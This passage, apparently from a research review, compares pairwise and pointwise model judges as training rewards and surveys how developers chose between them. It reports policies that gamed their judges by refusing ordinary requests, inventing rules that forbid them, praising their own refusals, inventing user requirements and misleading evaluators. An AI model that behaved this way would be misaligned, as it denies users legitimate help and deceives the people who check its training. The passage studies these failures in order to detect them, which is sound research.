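Win counts were only slightly better than the scalar model on both tests, and on MATH-500 they were slightly worse than the preference probability. Anchors were 4 to 5 points better than the scalar model. On tasks with answer keys, then, the case for comparing answers with a fixed set of anchors is stronger than the case for comparing them with each other.

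Zhang and colleagues also tested ArenaRL on data from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Accuracy at finding places that meet a user's requirements appears to have risen from 75 to 83 per cent. This is evidence that ArenaRL works in practice, but it doesn't show that ArenaRL works better than pointwise scoring, because they don't specify how the baseline was trained.

There is even less evidence from people. Zhang and colleagues compared their model evaluators' verdicts with human ones on travel and research tasks, and the two agreed 73.9 per cent of the time. That is reasonable support for the evaluators, and the gap between ArenaRL and the scoring methods is large enough that a fair number of mistakes wouldn't erase it. But an overall agreement rate doesn't show whether the mistakes favoured ArenaRL. A direct test would have people compare the answers of a policy trained on scores with those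 of a policy trained on comparisons, and ideally also rate each answer separately.

### Runs in which scoring won

Pointwise scoring did better than pairwise comparison in several cases, usually by a small margin. In ArenaRL's writing experiments, GSPO trained on scores reached 80.06 on open-ended questions from HelloBench, a benchmark of long answers, compared with 79.11 for ArenaRL. Zhang and colleagues suggest that performance on such questions depends mainly on what the model already knows, which a better reward can't change much. In Shen and colleagues' reruns, ordinary GRPO reached 61.98 on WritingBench, ahead of ArenaRL (61.73), ranked win rates (61.58) and Tournament-GRPO (61.43). On WildBench, training on scores with DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, reached 61.07, compared with 60.59 for RRC's win rates.

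In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GDPO trailed the all-pairs method by almost 6 points after one epoch but was level with it after two, at 50.71 against 50.57. GRPO with the same kind of scores by criterion reached only 41.20. GDPO's advantage over GRPO seems to come from how it combines the scores. It normalises each criterion separately, which stops a criterion with widely spread scores from outweighing one whose scores are close together. This suggests that some of the weakness of scoring comes from how developers add scores up, and that they can fix it without showing the judge two answers. But scoring eight reports on five to seven criteria, with a separate call for each criterion, takes 40 to 56 calls, while comparing all the pairs takes 28.

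## Training runs that check for reward hacking

In most of the training runs so far, another model graded the finished policies. Higher marks could mean that the answers were better, or that the policy had learned what scores well with model judges. Reward hacking is gaining reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure. To detect it, researchers track the policy with a measure that wasn't used in training, such as a stronger judge or an answer key. Few runs do this for both pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring, and their results conflict on which is less prone to reward hacking.

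### Checking one judge with another

A common check is to have two judges grade the policy's answers during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on rewards built from lists of criteria, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy every 20 steps. If both judges' scores rise, the answers are probably improving. If only the training judge's scores rise, the policy is probably exploiting that judge. Only a widening gap between their scores counts as evidence of hacking, so a judge that is always one point too generous doesn't affect the check.

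The paper warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth. If the same trick raises both judges' scores, the check does not detect the reward hacking.

### Judges that reason and judges that don't

Liu and colleagues used a stronger judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, to score answers from a public dataset. This produced about 164,000 training examples, which they used to train smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the stronger judge's scores. They then trained policies with the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

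Some of the pointwise judges gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges first learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward that fell with the square of their scoring error. The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, each trained for up to 1,200 steps with the judge's expected score as the reward.

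Every judge that didn't reason led to severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With a larger judge, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but the larger judge didn't prevent the hacking. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent it either, nor did giving the judge criteria that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt.

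With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the marks from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The table shows how closely some of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Pointwise judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final marks from gpt-oss-120b |
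|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers predicted training results poorly. Two judges with almost identical agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, had opposite results, and training with the judge that had the highest agreement led to reward hacking.

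### How the policies earned high marks

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent rules that forbade them and add a favourable assessment of its own refusal. gpt-oss-120b gave such answers high marks, even though its instructions already warned against this kind of manipulation. Rewriting the instructions to target this trick didn't help.

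So the policy had hacked both judges, and comparing their scores would not have revealed this. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges by comparing answers and was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 per cent of the time. The two Qwen policies did less well there, which the paper attributes to differences between the base models.

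Evaluating a policy with the protocol not used in training is not a sufficient safeguard against reward hacking. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chatbots for a consumer product, uses pointwise scores for training but calculates win rates with both a pointwise and a pairwise model. Using both could expose a trick that works under only one protocol. But both models started from the same version of Llama and were trained on the same preference data, so they may share other weaknesses.

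### The same experiment with pairwise judges

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two 8B judges that compared answers, using the win rate within each group as the reward. The judge that didn't reason matched 90.0 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, and the one that reasoned matched 94.8 per cent. As before, the non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking. The reasoning judge again produced a policy that had learned to deceive, and this policy did very well when gpt-oss-120b compared its answers with GPT-4o's.

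Like the pointwise policy, the pairwise policy praised its own answers and tried to mislead the judge about where they ended. It also made up user requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real, which could make the other answer look worse for not meeting them. A policy can gain from making another answer look worse only if the judge sees both, so pairwise comparison gives it one more way to cheat.

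The table gives the Arena-Hard scores of the two Llama policies trained with reasoning judges. The adjusted scores correct for style. The opponent was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the hard prompts, which are mostly technical questions.

| Training judge | Creative writing, adjusted | Creative writing, raw | Hard prompts, adjusted | Hard prompts, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
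| Pointwise, 4B | 89.6 | 85.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| Pairwise, 8B | 90.8 | 99.2 | 86.2 | 97.2 |

On the hard prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained in the pairwise run matched OpenAI's o3, which scored 86.8 after adjustment. A model that small would be very unlikely to match o3 without exploiting the judge, so the result suggests reward hacking.

The study shows that both protocols can be hacked, but the pairwise policy's lead over the pointwise one doesn't show that comparison is easier to hack. The pairwise policy's training judge was twice as large, and Arena-Hard compares answers, so it rewards tricks that make the competing answer look worse. The researchers also tried pairwise training with only one base policy because it was so slow.

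It also weakens the evidence from other training runs that used Arena-Hard to measure progress. RRC's gains are easier to trust because some of them also appeared on tests with answer keys.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found similar weaknesses in judges that check solutions without a reference answer. The judges' errors appeared with policies from two model families and persisted with stronger judges and with several judges together. Making the judge commit to its own answer first cut its acceptance rate for wrong solutions from 71.9 to 1.2 per cent. This works best when a question has one right answer. On the hard prompts, Arena-Hard's instructions also require the judge to write its own answer before comparing the others, but the pairwise policy still deceived GPT-4.1.

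### A conflicting result about reasoning

Reasoning judges don't always train better policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied pairwise judges of stories. The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit. It was right on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to imitate it and then trained policies by direct preference optimisation. For each prompt, the policy wrote two new stories and the judge compared them in both orders. The update excluded pairs with contradictory verdicts.

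At every size, judges that reasoned agreed with the reference judge more often than those that didn't. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. When the judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy's Elo rating peaked at 961 with the judge that answered immediately and 803 with the one that reasoned. With the reasoning judge, the policy's rating had fallen to 501 by step 460.

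Part of the conflict with Liu and colleagues' results may come from how the judges learned to reason. The reference judge wrote no reasoning for the smaller judges to copy, so they learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and the judges that Liu and colleagues trained that way also led to hacking. This doesn't explain why the judges without reasoning did so well. They may have had an advantage because the reference judge was trained by the same method and also answered immediately, so it could miss the same flaws they did. A limited follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different judge was inconclusive.

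### A test with known answers

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) made the most direct comparison of the two protocols in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems with known answers and used the answers only to measure hacking. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that they didn't update during training.

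In the pointwise version, the judge read one solution and voted several times on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes. In the pairwise version, the judge read two solutions and picked the better one, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge less likely to be misled by a wrong one. They gave the pointwise judge seven votes per solution so that both versions used the same number of judgments.

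The policy hacked the pairwise reward faster than the pointwise reward. It learned to get high rewards from the judge more efficiently, but comparing solutions didn't help the judge identify correct ones, because the judge also preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

One probable cause is that many pairs contain two right or two wrong solutions. If a policy solves 70 per cent of problems and its attempts succeed independently, this is true of 58 per cent of pairs. The share will be higher in practice, because problems vary in difficulty and attempts at the same problem therefore tend to succeed or fail together. In these pairs, something other than the final answer has to decide the winner, so the policy is rewarded for whatever else affects the judge's choice. A pointwise judge can give two correct solutions the same reward.

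This was a preliminary experiment, and Kenton and colleagues didn't examine the solutions in detail. They also changed the judge's question from whether a solution is correct to which of two solutions is better. Asking a pairwise judge only about correctness, with ties allowed, might have slowed the hacking. The result is still valuable because the evidence of hacking comes from an answer key rather than another model's judgment.

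### The claim that comparison reduces hacking

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the opposite result in *Writing-Zero*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write, once with a scalar reward model and once with a pairwise judge. They describe a typical hack of scalar rewards in creative writing, in which the policy adds a long explanation of how well its text meets the request, even when the text doesn't. They tracked both runs with a separate reward model and concluded that the pairwise run was much more resistant to hacking.

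However, the runs differed in more than the protocol. The pairwise judge wrote a critique based on principles chosen for each prompt, which the scalar model couldn't do. The pairwise run also replaced GRPO with an algorithm that picked a random answer from each group as the anchor and gave each other answer an advantage of +1 if it beat the anchor in every vote and −1 if it didn't. Any of these changes could have caused the difference in results.

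The best-known version of the claim comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking happens because GRPO enlarges tiny gaps between scores, an effect they call illusory advantage. In their account, the policy then learns to produce whatever feature caused those gaps.

The experiments trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. With HPSv2, a pointwise reward model, scores kept rising while the colours became over-saturated, and image quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, another pointwise model, the images became unnaturally dark. Neither problem appeared when a pairwise judge compared all the images in each group and each image's win rate served as its reward.

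The researchers identified the hacking by looking at the images. The table shows the trained generators' scores on automatic measures. UniGenBench tests whether an image matches its prompt. The other three measures rate image quality and weren't used as rewards.

| Reward | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
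| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The generators that produced over-saturated or dark images scored higher than the original generator on all three quality measures. These measures evidently failed to detect the hacking, so the pairwise run's high scores on them can't show that it was free of hacking. UniGenBench scores did fall with HPSv2, but not with UnifiedReward.

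The row with converted scores is a useful control because no judge compared any images. Wang and colleagues scored each image separately with UnifiedReward, then counted how many others in the group it outscored. This greatly reduced the darkening but added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench. Switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1. A developer could therefore get much of the protection against this hack by ranking pointwise scores, while the pairwise judge mainly helped the generator follow prompts.

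This control also casts doubt on the illusory advantage as an explanation, because ranking turns tiny gaps into large advantages too. Ranking does limit the reward for an outlier. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above the rest can get an advantage of up to 2.65 from its score but only 1.53 from coming first in a ranking. This could slow a drift towards extreme images without removing the judge's tendency to favour them.

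Wang and colleagues also reversed 10 per cent of the pairwise verdicts at random during training, and the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. This shows that the method resists random noise, but it doesn't show whether the method resists the consistent errors that reward hacking exploits.

In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with generated videos of unusual driving. Their two judges were better matched, because both used the same frozen image model to assess pictures of vehicles. The pairwise judge picked the better picture in 95 per cent of test pairs, and the pointwise judge in 91 per cent. The researchers then used each judge to train the video generator for 200 steps on five scenes: a left turn, a right turn, a spin, a rollover and a car at double speed.

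The evidence on reward hacking is a set of example pictures, in which the vehicles from the pairwise run have better shapes, textures and lighting. The pointwise run improved these only a little and sometimes produced visual faults, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. The faults could also mean that the generator had learned little from its reward, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right without a separate measure. The pairwise reward also had the advantage of counting a win only when the judge was at least 85 per cent sure, so most close calls earned nothing.

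The paper's main training curve can't show whether the generator hacked the reward, because the judge used to measure progress also supplied the reward. The curve shows this pairwise judge increasingly preferring the trained generator's vehicles to the original generator's, which would also happen if the generator had learned to exploit the judge.

The pairwise judge's higher accuracy may also explain the better pictures. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), also on image generation, proposes that reward models are easier to hack when they predict human preferences poorly. If so, a more accurate pointwise judge might have done as well. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because several of the more accurate judges that Liu, Raychev and their colleagues trained led to worse policies.

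## What developers chose and the reasons they gave

Developers who train models for release have mostly chosen the protocol according to the task. They usually have the judge compare answers for open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing a story. They usually have it assess one answer at a time when the task is to follow rules, stay faithful to a source or avoid harm. Their technical reports show what has worked in large training runs but rarely compare runs that differ only in protocol.

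### Three models from 2025

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose developers used both kinds of label. For helpfulness, an earlier model compared each pair of answers four times, in a random order each time. The developers averaged the four judgments, kept only pairs with a score difference above 1, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. This left 66,000 pairs. Random ordering balances the positions only on average. The same answer comes first all four times in one pair out of eight, and each answer comes first twice in only three pairs out of eight.

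The reward model trained on these pairs has a scalar output, so it probably scored one answer at a time during reinforcement learning, although the formula for its reward lists two. For safety, Guo and colleagues trained a second reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. They don't explain why they treated the two tasks differently, but a comparison would be a poor fit for safety, since the better of two answers may still be dangerous. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

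ByteDance's developers had the judge compare answers during reinforcement learning. In *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), the reward for creative writing and summaries is the judge's probability that one answer is better than another. The developers say direct comparison keeps the judge from paying too much attention to irrelevant details, though Tripathi and colleagues later found nearly the opposite. The developers also say comparison made training more stable, especially in runs that also included problems with checkable answers, and they cite experiments for this but show no figures.

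The developers suggest that the pairwise judge produced fewer outlier scores than a conventional reward model, which is plausible. A probability stays between 0 and 1, like a verdict of right or wrong, while a scalar reward model's scores have no fixed limits. Outliers also matter more here than under GRPO, because the developers trained a second model to predict the expected reward instead of rescaling the rewards in each group. If this is the explanation, an expected score on a fixed scale might have worked just as well.

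Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 acted as its own judge, ranking its answers to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs against written criteria, some of them meant to prevent reward hacking (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025). As the policy changed, the developers kept training the judge on problems with checkable answers so that its standards would keep up. They say they used comparison because open-ended tasks depend on subjective preferences. Their training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so, unlike GRPO, it doesn't enlarge small differences in reward.

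### Five levels and a fixed opponent

Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, has 501 billion parameters. To make it more helpful, Reflection trained it on public prompts asking for general knowledge or advice. The judge compared each answer with an anchor on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone, and chose one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. Reflection mapped these levels onto a scale from 0 to 1. It kept the answer and the anchor in the same order in every comparison for a given prompt, so that GRPO would cancel the order bias.

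Reflection rejected pointwise scores because they filled only about a quarter of the reward range within each group. It also rejected preference logits, the raw outputs behind a preference probability, because they saturated during training and gave nearly the maximum reward to answers that were hardly better than the anchor, or no better.

Saturation looks like the more serious problem. GRPO can stretch a narrow range of scores, along with their noise, but it can't restore the difference between a narrow win and an easy one if both earn close to 1. Reflection reports that the five-level verdicts beat both alternatives but gives no results for policies trained on the rejected rewards, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

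The anchors set the difficulty of the task. Some were so easy to beat that the reward was saturated from the start, and by the end of training the answers of mid-sized models had also become too easy to beat. For each prompt, Reflection generated candidate anchors with several models and used the first one, in a fixed order of priority, that passed checks for being accurate and up to date. It dropped the 2.6 per cent of prompts for which no candidate passed. Without these checks, the judge might have marked down a correct answer for contradicting a false anchor.

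Comparison didn't remove the judge's preference for long answers, so Reflection subtracted a penalty that grew linearly with the length of the final answer. Some of Beam's tool-use tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and this training led it to ask needless questions in ordinary conversations. To correct this, Reflection added two graders to the helpfulness reward. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions and self-validation, and the other penalised withheld content, such as unwarranted refusals. Reflection set the weight of each penalty based on how often the grader was right according to human labels. Self-validation resembles the self-praise Liu and colleagues found in their policies.

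In the first version of the training, the model's rating on Reflection's internal evaluation peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its judge. The second version levelled off early, and only the final one kept improving. Reflection attributes the progress to "stronger judges and anchor responses" and then to fixes for reward hacks. This wording doesn't make clear whether the first version had no anchors or just worse ones. Reflection also improved the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started, so the change from collapse to steady progress can't be credited to the protocol.

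### Checking Beam's judge against people

Reflection relied on people to detect when the policy was getting higher rewards from the judge without improving. Every two weeks, it collected new labels for recent checkpoints' answers to 200 to 300 prompts. Five people judged each pair, and the label was the mean of the three judgments that agreed most. Reflection used the labels to calibrate both the training judge and a separate judge for evaluation.

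Coverage had the most influence on people's preferences when the checkpoints were weak, but as the model improved, its influence declined and focus became more important. A judge calibrated only at the start would probably have kept rewarding coverage after people had begun to find the answers unfocused.

The annotators also rated the answers on each attribute from 1 to 5. These ratings mostly reflected a single quality factor, which correlated at 0.95 with the annotators' overall preferences. Ratings and comparisons agreed far more closely here than in the study by Bansal and colleagues, perhaps because the same people gave both judgments about the same pair.

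The evaluation judge predicted that Beam, the finished model, would win 56.5 per cent of comparisons with GLM-5.2, another open model. When people compared the two, Beam won 56.3 per cent. This is good evidence that Beam's rating wasn't merely a product of reward hacking. But the comparison covers only one opponent, and a judge can get the overall win rate right while misjudging many individual pairs, if its errors balance out. The result also doesn't show how a policy trained on scores would have done.

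### Two failed rewards for research reports

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained open models to search the web and write research reports. They first tried pointwise scoring, with a judge that marked each criterion as not satisfied (0), partially satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). About half of the reports scored close to 1, which made good and poor reports hard to tell apart. The researchers suspected that the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare a report with.

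They then had a stronger model write a reference report for each task and gave the policy's report a reward of 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy was still much weaker than the reference model, so it lost nearly every comparison and almost every reward was 0.

In the final design, the judge sees the policy's report and the reference together but scores both, from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Four broad criteria apply to every task: instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. Under each are more specific criteria for the task. A weighted average gives each report an overall score J between 0 and 1, and the relative score of the policy's report is

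S = J(report) / (J(report) + J(reference))

A report as good as the reference gets 0.5. For reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues convert S into one of five reward levels. The middle column below shows the overall score a report needs for each level, as a percentage of the reference's score.

| Relative score S | Share of the reference's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% or more | 1 |
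| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90–100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82–90% | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74–82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |

A weak policy can therefore earn more reward by narrowing its gap to the reference, even if it still loses. If the reference scores 0.80, improving a report from 0.60 to 0.70 raises its reward from 0.25 to 0.5. The steps also keep small fluctuations in the judge's scores from changing most rewards. But every report that matches the reference gets the maximum reward of 1, so a strong policy would eventually need better references. Keeping the order fixed also wouldn't completely cancel an order effect, because the effect could push a whole group of similar reports over a threshold.

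A separate check of the citations then adjusts the reward. The final value is

R = 0.75S′ + 0.25S′F

where S′ is the reward from the table and F is the share of checkable citations that support the claims attached to them. A report with S′ = 0.75 gets 0.75 if all its citations hold up and 0.56 if none do. Good citations can't rescue a report that earned 0 for its content.

Xie and colleagues base their reasons on rewards they observed, but they don't compare policies trained with each design. The rejected scoring method had only three marks per criterion, while the final one has a continuous scale. A finer scale might have relieved some of the crowding near 1, even without a reference report.

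They also tried direct preference optimisation, using the scores to pick the better of two reports. Training was unstable and prone to overfitting, and the reports didn't improve much. They say this is because long reports differ in many ways at once, and a small difference in score may not correspond to a real difference in quality.

### Role-play and creative writing

Two 2026 papers use comparison for tasks that depend heavily on taste, and both keep the number of judge calls low by giving each answer a single opponent. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained small models at China Telecom to play characters. Their method, PPR-GDE, divides a group of answers into random pairs and judges each pair in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, it leaves both answers out of the update. Judging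 eight answers this way takes eight calls, as many as scoring each one once. The second-best answer can count as a loser if it is paired with the best one.

The method also gives shorter winning answers a larger reward. It multiplies each winner's reward by the length of the group's shortest winning answer divided by the winner's own length, so a winner twice as long as the shortest gets half the reward. A further reward encourages answers that differ in meaning.

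A 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPR-GDE averaged 4.17 for role-play quality, compared with 4.06 under ordinary GRPO. The average rose from 3.97 to 4.21 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but fell from 4.15 to 4.05 for a 0.6-billion-parameter one. When Cao and colleagues replaced the comparisons with scalar rewards and kept the diversity reward, the score for consistency with the character's style fell from 4.99 to 4.22. They take this as evidence that comparison is critical. But the number of distinct clusters of answers also rose from 2.3 to 7.7, so the diversity reward had probably overwhelmed the scalar one.

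Their results include a fairer test, between GRPO with scalar rewards and PPR-GDE without the diversity reward. Pairwise comparison still scored higher, but only by 4.97 to 4.88 on style and 4.90 to 4.79 on knowledge of the character. Its lead was larger on general answer quality, at 2.81 to 2.51. The runs still differed in the adjustment for length and the removal of inconsistent pairs, either of which could account for some of the gain.

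In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models at Baidu to write long stories and short greetings. The judge first writes criteria for the request, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card. It then compares each of six answers with another drawn from the same group, and the reward is +2 for a win and −2 for a loss. Wei and colleagues randomly swapped the order of the answers while training the judge, instead of having it compare each pair in both orders.

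They argue that a pointwise score of "8/10" means little without a reference, that scores vary with the difficulty of the prompt, and that comparison reduces reward hacking, including a bias towards wordy answers. They cite earlier work, including that of Jia and colleagues, but don't train a policy on pointwise scores. The argument about difficulty is weak in this setting, because GRPO already removes differences that affect every answer to a prompt. They also needed a length penalty to stop short pieces from growing too long, so comparison alone evidently didn't solve that problem.

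The judge agreed with the preferences in LitBench, a benchmark of stories, 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 78 per cent for the best conventional reward models. That supports the judge's accuracy but doesn't isolate the effect of seeing two answers. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score rose from 77.1 to 82.4, though other parts of the reward may have contributed a good deal to this gain. The reward deducts 5 points from a long piece without a plan or a short one with a plan. An answer that wins its comparison but breaks this rule therefore gets −3, while one that loses but follows the rule gets −2.

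### Tasks that kept single-answer rewards

The developers who adopted comparison for open-ended tasks used other methods elsewhere. In Beam's instruction-following training, a program checks rules such as length or forbidden words, and a judge checks that the answer addresses the request. An answer has to pass both, because training with the program alone taught the model to follow the rules but neglect the task. Kimi K2's developers added a similar check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

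Some of Beam's prompts have an average of about 22 requirements that only a judge can assess. Reflection gives a reward of 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. It found that this produced more answers that met every requirement than averaging the results or giving partial credit did. Such a reward works only once the policy is fairly good. If a policy meets each of 22 requirements 95 per cent of the time, independently, about a third of its answers earn the reward. At 80 per cent, fewer than 1 in 100 do, and most groups would contain only zeros.

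For faithfulness, one judge checks whether Beam's answer covers the whole request and another checks each claim against the supplied documents. Reflection found that judges become less reliable as the documents get longer, so it also built tasks from databases, where a program can verify the answer. A pairwise judge would have had to read a second answer as well as the same documents.

Factual calibration has the simplest scale. A judge compares the answer with a known correct one and gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p by answering, so it should answer only when p is above 0.5. A developer who wanted a more cautious model could raise the reward for declining.

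Reflection had started with five levels that also distinguished confident answers from hedged ones. The finer scale gave the policy more to manipulate, and the policy learned to exploit the way the judge inferred confidence from wording. With only three levels, ties are common, so Reflection sampled 16 answers to each candidate question in advance and discarded questions on which every answer earned the same reward.

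### Choices and reasons by task

The table separates reasons that rest on a reported comparison or observation from those that the developers only assert.

| System and task | Protocol | Stated reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, helpfulness | Pairwise labels, scalar reward model | Captures human preferences | Asserted |
| DeepSeek-R1, safety | Single-answer labels | Separates safe answers from unsafe ones | Asserted |
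| Seed1.5-Thinking, writing and summaries | Pairwise probability | Less attention to irrelevant details | Asserted |
| Seed1.5-Thinking, writing and summaries | Pairwise probability | More stable training | Experiments cited without figures |
| Kimi K2, open-ended tasks | Pairwise ranking by the model itself | Quality is subjective | Asserted |
| Kimi K2, instructions and faithfulness | Single-answer checks | A judge can detect missed instructions and unsupported claims | Asserted |
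| Beam, helpfulness | Five-level comparison with an anchor | Scores were compressed and logits saturated | Comparison reported without training results |
| Beam, instruction following | Single-answer, all or nothing | More answers met every requirement | Comparison with other scoring rules, not with pairwise judging |
| Beam, faithfulness | Single-answer, claim by claim | Every claim needs support in the documents | Asserted |
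| Beam, factual calibration | Single-answer, three levels | The policy exploited a five-level scale | Observed in training |
| QUEST, research reports | Joint scoring with a reference | Half the scores were near the maximum, then nearly every report lost | Observed rewards, no comparison of trained policies |
| QUEST, tasks with verifiable answers | Single-answer, by criterion | Gives partial credit where right or wrong would not | Asserted |
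| PPR-GDE, role-play | Random pairs in both orders | Relative quality is easier to judge | Training runs that also differed in other ways |
| UniCreative, creative writing | Comparison with another sampled answer | Scores are ambiguous and easier to hack | Asserted, citing earlier work |
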